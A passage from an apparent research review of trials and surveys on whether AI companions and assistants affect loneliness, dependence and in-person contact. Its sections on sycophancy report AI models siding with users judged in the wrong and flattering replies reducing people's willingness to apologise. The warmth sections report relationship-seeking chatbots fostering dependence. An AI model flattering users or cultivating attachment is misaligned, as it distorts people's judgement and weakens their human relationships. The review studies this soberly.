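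The model behaved normally at λ = 0, and was warmest at λ = 1 and coldest at λ = −1. An instruction to be friendly would have been hard to make half as strong, and a participant's messages might have overridden it. In a separate test with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed coherent.

People preferred a moderately warm chatbot, finding it most engaging at λ = 0.5, while the version at λ = 1 put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at λ = 0.28. Models became more relationship-seeking each year, so ordinary assistants were moving towards the level that had the strongest effects in the trial.

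But much of the appeal wore off. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by about 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by about 0.19. People found the two versions about equally helpful throughout.

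A company that trained its chatbot on first impressions like these would overestimate how much more its users will enjoy the warmer model a month later.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). A smoker can crave a cigarette without enjoying it much. Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting also diverge when people talk to a warm chatbot.

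The main measure of wanting was separation distress, the sadness people reported each week about conversations ending. On a 100-point scale, it was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. Distress rose by about 2 points a week on average across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. People who had used a relationship-seeking version also scored about 6 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future.

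Excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment grows. Kirk and colleagues accept this, but point out that people also felt less understood by the chatbot and less connected to it over the month, especially with the warmer versions. A more serious difficulty is that distress rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. They may have been sad that the chats were ending, as people are at the end of a holiday, without having grown steadily more attached.

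When the month ended, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had only one conversation, which implies that roughly 28% of that group said goodbye. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the ones within the month-long trial.

Kirk's team also sorted participants by whether they had come to like the chatbot more or less, and to want it more or less. About 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because 25% of people would fall into this group if liking and wanting each rose or fell at random. Comparing the randomly assigned versions gives better evidence. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding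 one, about one more showed the pattern. Discussing emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version, rather than political topics with a relationship-avoiding one, produced one more case for every 11 people.

People's behavior after other trials gives less reason to worry about wanting. De Freitas reports that participants in Guingrich and Graziano's trial were more likely to form a habit of playing the word games than of chatting with Replika. In Li's trial, students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue, ahead of those who had chatted with Sam. People may feel sad when a chatbot leaves, or say they would like another, without going on to use one every day. However, these follow-ups were small, and Kirk's result concerns a minority of users.

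Four weeks of talking with a warmer, relationship-seeking chatbot did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health compared with a relationship-avoiding one. The two groups differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). They differed by 0.04 SD in social health, which combined loneliness with social connectedness, and this difference could have been due to chance. People were in a slightly better mood right after talking with the warmer chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month.

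What people talked about mattered a little more. Those who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the politics group's was somewhat better. So emotional conversations may have lacked a benefit that political ones had, rather than done harm. People were randomly assigned to emotional or political topics, and the difference offers some support for the idea that talking daily about one's problems was part of what went wrong in France.

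A chatbot's incomplete memory of earlier chats probably matters less than De Freitas's objection to Li's trial suggests. In Kirk's trial, giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. Even without that memory, the warm versions gave people the impression of adapting to them.

### Assigned use and chosen use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, but let them decide how much longer to chat. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person both a mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal questions, impersonal questions or a free choice of topic), which made nine conditions.

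People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and one averaged nearly 28. But the researchers didn't assign how long people chatted, so something else in their lives may explain the difference, as with the heavy internet users in Pittsburgh.

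The differences between assigned conditions were tiny. After adjusting for time spent chatting, Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely than those assigned to text, and that people assigned personal questions were slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topic.

Even these small differences may come from the adjustment. People with a voice chatbot talked for about six minutes a day, and people who typed did so for just over four. Ten minutes a day was therefore more unusual among people who typed, so those who used the chatbot that much may have been more likely to be having a bad month. Comparing ten-minute voice users with ten-minute text users could make voice look helpful even if it had no effect. The adjustment could also make personal questions look harmful, because people assigned those questions talked for less time than people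 who could choose any topic.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether it contributed to either change. Fang and colleagues suggest that holidays or the season might explain them.

### Companions as a secure base

De Freitas makes a more hopeful case for AI companions, based on attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. In this theory, people use an attachment figure as a safe haven, someone they go to for comfort when they are upset. They can also use that person as a secure base, someone whose support makes them confident enough to go out and try things, as when a toddler explores a playground while a parent watches from a bench.

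If people can use an AI companion as a secure base, it should help them in other parts of their lives. A shy student might practise a difficult conversation with the companion and then find it easier to talk to a roommate.

The best evidence for this comes from a six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that among students given the app, their sense of belonging grew and they felt closer to their university, while the control group changed little. Students with the app used it on about 3.5 days a week, although the trial required only two. De Freitas, one of the researchers, reports that they also became less lonely than the control group.

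Cachia and colleagues suspect that the app worked partly because it encouraged students to do things for their relationships, such as thanking someone. A student who thanks a friend on the app's advice may feel closer to people more because of the friend's reaction than because of the chat. A weekly email with the same suggestions might have worked as well, but a comparison with students who got nothing can't show whether it would. The app also differs from companions designed to keep users talking.

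De Freitas concedes that the evidence that AI companions serve as a secure base is weaker than the evidence that people find comfort in them. The paper cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers practised social interactions with AI companions, but the survey could not show whether their real conversations went better. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, participants who saw Replika as humanlike reported better relationships, but these were their own impressions.

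De Freitas also criticises the evidence that companions replace human contact, because the strongest studies of this, including Fang and colleagues' trial, had no comparison group without AI. That criticism is fair, but it applies much less to the French trial, where the control group carried on as usual and the people asked to talk to AI ate more dinners alone.

A pilot programme in New York also reported less loneliness after nearly 1,000 older adults had used an AI chatbot, Osmonbekov writes. Such a fall is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people often join a programme when they feel at their worst. If participants started 1 SD lonelier than average, and loneliness scores correlated at 0.8 from one season to the next, their average would be expected to fall by 0.2 SD even if the chatbot did nothing. Still, the programme reached people whom most of the trials did not,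 and some may have had few other people to talk to. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger told Fortune that chatbots offer something, though they can't replace the richness of relationships.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Loneliness in the chatbot group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 296 adults after exclusions, 15 minutes | A stranger, YouTube or sitting alone | Fell about as much as with a stranger |
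| Li and colleagues | 296 students, 2 weeks | A fellow student or a journal | No better than with a journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 21 days | Word games | No detectable difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 28 days | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Tiny differences |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same chatbot | No detectable difference in social health |
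| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 adults, 28 days | Life as usual | Rose |
| Cachia and colleagues | Students, 6 weeks | No app | Fell |

Some of these results are compatible because researchers measured loneliness at different times. A person can feel less lonely right after a chat and lonelier by the end of the month. French participants enjoyed their conversations but still ended up lonelier, and people in Kirk's trial felt better briefly, with no lasting benefit. A company that asks users how they feel as they close the app would find only the short-term improvement.

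The choice of comparison can also change the result. In De Freitas and colleagues' trial, the change in loneliness favored the chatbot group by nearly 12 points over people who sat alone. But about 5 of those points came from the people sitting alone, who grew lonelier during their 15 minutes without a phone or a book. Few people choose to spend time that way. Compared with people who watched YouTube, the chatbot group's advantage was less than a third as large.

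Most participants would not have chosen an AI companion. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. Someone who talks to Replika every night because he enjoys it may benefit more than someone who does it for a study, or he may be more likely to become dependent. These trials are therefore better evidence about offering chatbots to everyone as a remedy for loneliness than about the people who already use companions most.

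The effect may also depend on how lonely people were to begin with. Dunn points out that university students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion might do more for isolated older adults, an idea known as the compensation hypothesis. If 10% of people in a trial were isolated and became 0.3 SD less lonely, while everyone else became 0.1 SD lonelier, average loneliness would still rise by 0.06 SD. The French team planned to compare people who started out more and less lonely, which could reveal such a split. In the Flourish trial, the benefits did not clearly depend on students' initial mental health, but students in poor mental health are not necessarily isolated.

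Isolated people may also have better options than a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers phoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and loneliness fell. Callers cost more than software, and some people would rather not talk to a stranger. But a trial comparing callers with chatbots among people who live alone would be more useful to a town council deciding what to pay for than another trial comparing chatbots with sitting in silence.

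## Trials of assistants used for everyday tasks and advice

Most people who open ChatGPT want help with a task, so trials that ask volunteers to chat with an AI companion reveal little about them. Dora Zhao and colleagues therefore recruited people who already relied on an assistant and paid them to stop using it. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Zhao, who led the trial, said that many experiments had already studied what happens when people start using AI. By 2026 the more useful question was how years of use had changed people's lives.

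### Two weeks without an assistant

The trial ran from May to July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. About half gave up AI assistants for 14 days. The others gave them up for one day, which made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

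Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also had more in-person contact (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD). In daily surveys, the gap between the groups in how many people they interacted with widened over the two weeks. The two-week group's mood did not measurably improve, whereas people who left Facebook in 2018 showed a clearer improvement in mood than in loneliness.

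People who lost their AI assistants had more contact with friends, and their working time did not measurably change. If the assistants had been helping people's social lives by saving them time, these people should have worked longer and seen less of their friends.

Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. It may not have grown, because the team's figures imply overlapping 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD during the trial and 0.03 to 0.30 SD afterwards.

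People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving it up, but those who used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant gradually becomes part of people's routines. Early adopters may also differ in other ways, such as having more friends or colleagues to turn to. If the problem is lost contact with other people, heavy daily users might also be expected to benefit more, but minutes of use may be a poor measure of lost contact, since an hour spent editing one report may replace fewer conversations than five quick questions do.

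Uneven dropout is a weakness of the trial. The survey at the end of the two weeks was completed by 85.9% of the two-week group but only 74.3% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. At the same completion rate, the one-day group would have had about 37 more people. For their absence to explain the whole 0.10 SD difference, those 37 would need to have become about 0.74 SD less lonely than the others in their group. That is unlikely, though a milder imbalance could have inflated the result. About 19% of those who finished in the two-week group had used AI at some point during the break, which probably made the benefit look smaller.

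The social outcomes are also self-reported. At the follow-up, people in the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group did (0.43 SD), but in the ChatGPT records that about half of all participants shared, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. The two-week group may also have overstated how much they saw their friends. But they didn't report better moods, as they probably would have if they had simply wanted to say that the break did them good.

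Like the 2018 Facebook trial, this one left out people who would have wanted more than a set amount to take part, here $40 a week. A grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants, but the company had no role in the design or analysis and would not have hoped for this result.

Dolan notes that the team planned for effects of at least 0.30 SD, three times the effect it found on loneliness. Repeated surveys allowed the trial to detect smaller effects, but an estimate below about 0.09 SD would still not have been statistically significant. If giving up AI really reduces loneliness by 0.05 SD, most trials like this one would miss the effect, and any that detected it would overstate it by three-quarters or more. The team also changed its main analysis after registering a plan, although a check closer to the plan gave a similar estimate. The true effect is therefore more likely to be below 0.10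 SD than well above it.

### Asking a person instead

Some participants described the reverse of instrumental displacement, asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues when they had no assistant. But only 7.7% of the written answers from the two-week group (about 20 people) mentioned turning to people for something they would have sought from AI. To account for the whole 0.10 SD fall in loneliness on their own, each of them would have had to become about 1.3 SD less lonely, which is an implausibly large change.

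So more people probably asked for help than mentioned it, and the break probably worked in other ways too. The researchers asked how people's social interactions had changed, and few would think to mention asking a colleague about a spreadsheet. Others said they had more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%), or felt more present in conversation (8.5%). A break from any absorbing software might have the same effects. Another 42.3% noticed little or no change.

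The earlier experiment in which students looked for a campus building suggested that a phone can replace a request to a stranger. An assistant can also replace requests to colleagues at work. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 office workers to imagine preparing a presentation, with or without AI, and to rate how likely they were to seek and use a colleague's feedback. With AI, their ratings were 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, while the drops for looking up facts and for seeking reassurance could have been due to chance. Even without AI, workers were less inclined to turn to colleagues for facts than for reassurance.

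Participants were about 0.31 points more willing to ask when colleagues could see the AI conversation in a shared workspace than when it was private. Some said they would not have to explain the problem from scratch, or that colleagues could see they had already tried. Participants were only reporting what they would do in imagined situations, and the researchers recruited only people who used AI regularly and did not distrust it.

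Interviews suggest that something similar happens in real workplaces, but its extent is easy to overestimate. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers. One of them now took 80–90% of their questions to Claude, but also asked far more questions than before. If someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week, and now asks 50 questions but takes 80% of them to Claude, they still ask colleagues ten. About half of the interviewees said that collaboration in their teams had not changed. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to them with fewer questions, but acknowledged that the junior staff got better answers and learned faster.

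In the largest experiment on office workers, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly gave half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and video calls. Microsoft's software recorded what the workers did. Those with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email but about as long in meetings as those without it.

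The experiment is good evidence against a rapid collapse of contact at work because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it ran in 2023 and 2024, with much weaker models than today's, and a worker can't cancel a team's meetings alone. The software also couldn't record questions asked in person. The researchers didn't see what the emails contained, so they couldn't tell whether people wrote to each other less or just got through their inboxes faster.

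People who don't use an assistant can also lose help from others. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) reports interviews with 17 computing students at seven North American universities. When students asked classmates for help, the classmates often passed on an AI answer or told them to ask the AI. Some students felt isolated and missed solving problems with friends. Zhao's trial could underestimate this loss, because a student who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks may still get its answers when asking a classmate about an assignment.

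### Being understood without effort

Assistants' advice on personal matters may also affect how people see their friends. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested this in five studies with 3,075 Americans. They instructed one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to agree with users and support their views. For a neutral version, they had the model draft a reply and then remove any affirming language. Some of the studies also included a version that challenged users.

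In the first study, people described a personal problem and rated the support they would want. They wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from either. In a second study, people who discussed a problem with the sycophantic version felt that it gave them more understanding and recognition than the neutral one did, but they did not rate its practical advice any higher.

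The third study asked 592 people to name a friend, relative or partner they would normally consult. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to make this person understand (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). Both differences were somewhat larger when the person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

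To see whether this lasted, the team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it about matters such as whether to end a friendship. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Users of the sycophantic version also came closer to treating the AI as equal to friends and family for advice.

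Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing humans with the AI. Suppose a man rates how well his friends understand him at 5.5 out of 7. If he rates his chatbot 4.9, his friends seem clearly better. If he rates it 5.4, they seem only slightly better, although they have done nothing differently. In the trial, people's ratings of how well they felt understood were on average 0.56 points higher for humans than for the neutral AI, but only 0.13 points higher than for the sycophantic AI. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The ratings of the AI alone did not account for that difference.

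That pattern fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the gap depends partly on how well people feel their friends understand them. People who feel poorly understood by their friends will have a small gap and will probably enjoy their friends' company less, even if they never compare them with a chatbot. The gap could therefore predict satisfaction better than the AI's score alone even if no one makes the comparison. A better test would vary how well the chatbot seemed to understand people and prompt only some of them to compare it with a friend.

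It's also unclear whether satisfaction fell compared with using no AI. A fourth group had no assigned chatbot, but its members didn't take the weekly surveys that asked about social satisfaction. The sycophantic version may have made human company less satisfying, or the neutral version may have made it more satisfying. Participants also discussed 12 choices of doubtful wisdom in three weeks, which is more than most people would, and agreement could do the most damage on such topics.

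In the last study, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% still most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, much of a warm chatbot's early appeal wore off. But over the three weeks of Ibrahim's study, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic version, so the appeal of feeling understood may last longer.

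### Apologising after a quarrel

Sycophantic advice may also make people less willing to end a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 AI models on forum posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster in the sample to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

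In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each talked to an AI about a real conflict from their past. Some talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, and others to one that disapproved. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, a reduction of 10%. The reductions were larger, at 28% and 21%, in two experiments where people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

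Cheng and colleagues suspect that the sycophantic replies kept people focused on themselves, because they mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. Ibrahim's team had a similar concern about its own results, that people might be less satisfied with their friends after a chatbot had sided against those friends. But in an extra study with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral AI.

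Both findings can be right because the teams used different comparisons. Suppose someone's willingness to apologise is 4.4 out of 7 before the conversation. If endorsement leaves it there and criticism raises it to 4.9, the two groups differ by half a point even though endorsement didn't lower it. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version to check this. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which may also help explain why Ibrahim's neutral and sycophantic versions produced similar levels of blame. Blaming someone less is also different from being ready to apologise.

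The relevant comparison for a sycophantic assistant is whomever the person would otherwise have asked. A man who consults the assistant instead of a sister who tells him when he is wrong loses her criticism, but he may lose little if he would otherwise have asked a friend who always takes his side. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply, endorsement affected their judgement about as much as when participants were told it came from an AI. This suggests that flattery from a friend is no safer, but the models they tested endorsed people's actions far more often than humans did.

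### Fewer occasions, or a higher standard

Instrumental displacement alone would remove occasions for contact, so people would see each other less often but enjoy it as much. With comparison alone, people would come to expect more and so enjoy the same amount of contact less.

Ibrahim's results fit the second pattern. Zhao's fit the first better, but they don't rule out the second, since people who gave up their assistants also lost any flattery from them. Their satisfaction with social contact rose by 0.14 SD, though this could have been due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, greater satisfaction accounted for more of the later fall in loneliness than extra time with people did. But people may have started to enjoy company more because they were already becoming less lonely.

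Confiding less in friends could also lead people to see them less. Someone who feels they have already talked a problem through with an assistant may still have dinner with a friend but never mention it. Ibrahim's measure of time spent together would not detect that. If such dinners become less rewarding, the two may eventually meet less often, but three weeks is probably too short to see this.

Training an assistant to flatter less could reduce the harm from comparison, but it would do little about the contact people lose when they ask an assistant instead of each other. A blunt assistant can supply a soup recipe as well as a flattering one can, and the better its answers become, the less reason a student has to phone a parent.

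## Surveys that follow chatbot users for a year

The trials of AI companions lasted six weeks at most, which may be too short for a friendship to lapse after a few disappointing dinners. Researchers also told participants to chat. Panel surveys can follow people for much longer, and respondents use chatbots for their own reasons.

### Telling which came first

Suppose a researcher questions two people in January and again in May. Each rates their loneliness from 0 to 10 and reports how many days a week they talk to a chatbot for company.

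| | January | May, if loneliness leads to use | May, if use leads to loneliness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Loneliness 6, chats 1 day | Loneliness 6, chats 4 days | Loneliness 6, chats 1 day |
| Ben | Loneliness 3, chats 4 days | Loneliness 3, chats 4 days | Loneliness 5, chats 4 days |

In January the lonelier person chats less, so a single survey might suggest that chatbots keep loneliness away. The second survey shows who changed. Loneliness and use can also feed each other, so researchers with many respondents estimate both effects, using a pair of equations like these:

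loneliness in May = a × loneliness in January + b × use in January

use in May = c × use in January + d × loneliness in January

If b is positive, heavy users end up lonelier than their January loneliness would predict. If d is positive, lonely people end up chatting more than their January use would predict.

Some people are always lonelier and chat more than others, perhaps because they are shy. With three or more survey rounds, researchers can compare each person with their own average, which accounts for lasting differences like shyness. It doesn't account for causes that begin during the study. If Ben starts working nights in January, the new schedule may make him chat more right away, because nobody else is awake at 3 a.m., and make him lonelier by May, because his friends have stopped inviting him out.

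The gap between surveys also limits what they can detect. If chatting makes people lonelier for two weeks and the effect then fades, surveys four months apart will mostly miss it.

### Four surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed 2,149 adults over 12 months with four rounds of questions. Half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Only 979 people answered all four rounds, and another 466 answered three.

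Each time, people reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so at all. All respondents also rated how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt and answered a broader set of questions about social connection.

On the single question about isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

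In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn's explanation is that the broader measure captures a stable view of oneself, which a few months with a chatbot would hardly change, whereas feelings of isolation come and go. That is plausible, but a real effect could also be too small to detect on a measure that barely changes, so the lack of a detected effect doesn't show that chatbots leave social connection intact.

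The difference could also come from measurement error. Two women might both rate their isolation at 4 out of 7 in January, even though one is lonelier and chats more for that reason. In May she answers 5. Chatting then seems to have made her lonelier, but she was already that lonely in January and her first answer didn't show it. This error is less likely with a longer questionnaire, and the apparent effect of chatbot use was not significant on the longer one. Loneliness predicted later chatbot use on both measures, so that finding is firmer. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

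They checked for some events that might have caused both changes, including moving house, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent. People tended to feel less connected four months after a break-up, but they did not use chatbots more, so break-ups are unlikely to explain the pattern. Night shifts, illness and slow estrangement from a friend remain possible explanations.

In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk described the effects as small and about equal in both directions, and cautioned against calling them a "spiral". A simple calculation supports that caution. If each effect were 0.05 SD, someone whose chatbot use rose by 1 SD would become 0.05 SD more isolated, and that isolation would raise their use by only 0.0025 SD four months later. This feedback adds almost nothing to the original increase, so use would have to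 stay high for some other reason, such as habit, to do much damage.

Similar methods give a different result when people use the internet to communicate with other people. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* followed 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 and over through four rounds between 2011 and 2022. Those who used the internet more for social purposes were later slightly less lonely, by 0.07 SD, and loneliness did not predict later use. This fits the earlier argument that communication technologies were beneficial because of human contact. But the researchers found no sign that the benefit came from gaining regular contacts, and older Dutch people differ from chatbot users in many ways.

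*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed Chinese vocational students three times over a shorter period. Students who felt supported by chatbots in the second round were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The model that compares students with their own averages failed to produce an estimate, so lasting differences between students may explain some of these results.

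### Who does worse on Character.AI

Folk and Dunn surveyed ordinary adults, most of whom never used a chatbot socially. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and had talked to at least three of its characters. Robert Kraut, who had studied the Pittsburgh families, was part of the team. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, surveyed people only once, but its results show which users were worse off.

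Companionship was the main reason for using the chatbots for 11.8% of users, and single people were slightly less likely to name it than people with partners. But when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

Those who named companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than other users who were equally involved with their chatbots. Zhang and colleagues call this figure standardised, but the other figures in their table look like points on a seven-point scale. If this one is too, the gap is a little over a third of a standard deviation. It was smaller but still clear when they identified companionship from people's descriptions or from the chats that 237 users shared.

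In the full sample, people who used chatbots more intensively tended to report higher well-being. This association came from people who used chatbots mainly for purposes other than companionship. Among those who named companionship as their main purpose, the estimated association was close to zero. The intensity scale also includes an item about being proud to say one uses chatbots, and cheerful people may be more likely to agree with it.

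People who were more willing to disclose personal matters to the chatbot had slightly higher well-being if their main use was something other than companionship. Among those who named companionship as their main use, each additional standard deviation of disclosure was associated with well-being about 0.3 points lower. This second result rests on about 133 people and was not statistically significant when the team identified companionship from users' own descriptions.

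Existing distress may be one reason that people who disclosed more had lower well-being. Of the conversations with the most personal disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state have low well-being before the conversation starts. Stanford University (2026) announced that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", a causal claim that a single survey can't support.

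People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in disclosed more to chatbots and were somewhat more likely to name companionship as a use. Having one standard deviation fewer close ties went with about a three-percentage-point higher chance of naming it. As the compensation hypothesis assumes, people with less human support did seek out a substitute, but they did not appear to gain more from it. The link between companionship use and low well-being was about as strong for people with few close ties as for people with many, though a group of 133 is too small to rule out a modest difference.

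Older people may be an exception. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, and the difference was larger among those with fewer human connections. Users who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. This was also a single survey of a non-random sample, but it fits Dunn's suggestion that companions might do more for isolated older adults than for students.

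### A year with the same users

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then 108 of the 439 had stopped. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217.

Using chatbots 1 SD more intensively at the start predicted 0.43 SD more intensive use later, 0.32 SD more reliance on them for companionship and 0.28 SD more disclosure to them. Early disclosure did not predict heavier use or more reliance on them for companionship. Frequent chatting may therefore lead to attachment even in people who weren't seeking it, although people disposed to become attached may also chat more from the start.

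The team then looked at time with other people. Those using chatbots 1 SD more intensively at follow-up spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person. For companionship use and disclosure, the differences were 0.14 and 0.15 SD. Each SD of time in person went with well-being about 0.14 SD higher. The estimated effect of intensive use on well-being through lost time with people is the product:

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 SD

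This is a very small effect. Zhang and colleagues write that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and well-being, but by their figures it accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the link. The rest was no longer statistically significant.

The team also assumed the order of events. They measured chatbot use, time in person and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the results would fit equally well if people who feel low cancel plans and then talk to a chatbot. Time in person included time with colleagues, so losing a job could also reduce it. Because the first survey didn't ask about time in person, nobody knows whether heavy users had cut back on seeing people or had always seen fewer.

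Even if a survey found that chatbot users talked less after a year, it would need to compare them with other people. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer analysed recordings from 22 studies and estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year between 2005 and 2019. Chatbots can't have caused that decline, which may have continued since.

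A year's gap between surveys is most useful for testing whether early behaviour predicts later well-being, and here the evidence was weak. After the team controlled for initial well-being and chatbot use at follow-up, early use had no clear association with later well-being. The team then replaced use at follow-up with weighted combinations of early and later use. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as early use got more weight. This could mean that only recent use matters, or that feeling bad leads people to use chatbots.

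The follow-up also reversed a result from the first study, which compared users at a single point in time and found that intensive use was associated with higher well-being. Once the team adjusted for how people felt a year earlier, intensive use was associated with slightly lower well-being. The second comparison better accounts for the possibility that happier people were keener on their chatbots, but it covers far fewer users.

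The team lost 63% of the original sample, mostly because nearly 60% of the first group had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and could not be reached. The people who returned had used chatbots less intensively and had lower well-being at the start than those who did not. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of intensity. The study therefore has the least follow-up data on the heaviest users, for whom the concern is greatest. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, but they could not correct for reasons for leaving that the survey did not record.

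### Where panels and trials agree

Folk and Dunn's result on isolation agrees with the French trial, in which people asked to have personal conversations with AI became lonelier. This agreement strengthens the evidence somewhat because the two studies have different weaknesses. The French trial assigned people at random, which rules out hidden causes such as a new night shift, while Folk and Dunn's respondents had chosen to use chatbots.

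The findings on time with people are similarly consistent. Heavy users in Zhang's panel saw other people less, the French participants ate more dinners alone, and the people whom Zhao and colleagues paid to stop using assistants had more in-person contact. The trials make it more plausible that chatbot use causes some of the difference in the panel, but they don't show how much.

The relief people feel straight after a chat, which Dunn calls "the easy thing to test", is weak evidence about a year of use. Dunn's own two-week trial did not find that the chatbot made students lonelier, and UBC stressed that the trial had not shown chatbots to be harmful. But the trial was too small to detect an effect of the size Folk describes.

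These surveys may also average together uses that have opposite effects. Folk and Dunn counted asking for advice and seeking companionship as the same kind of use. In another experiment by Dunn's group, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. Such advice could bring people closer to each other, even if using AI for companionship isolates them.

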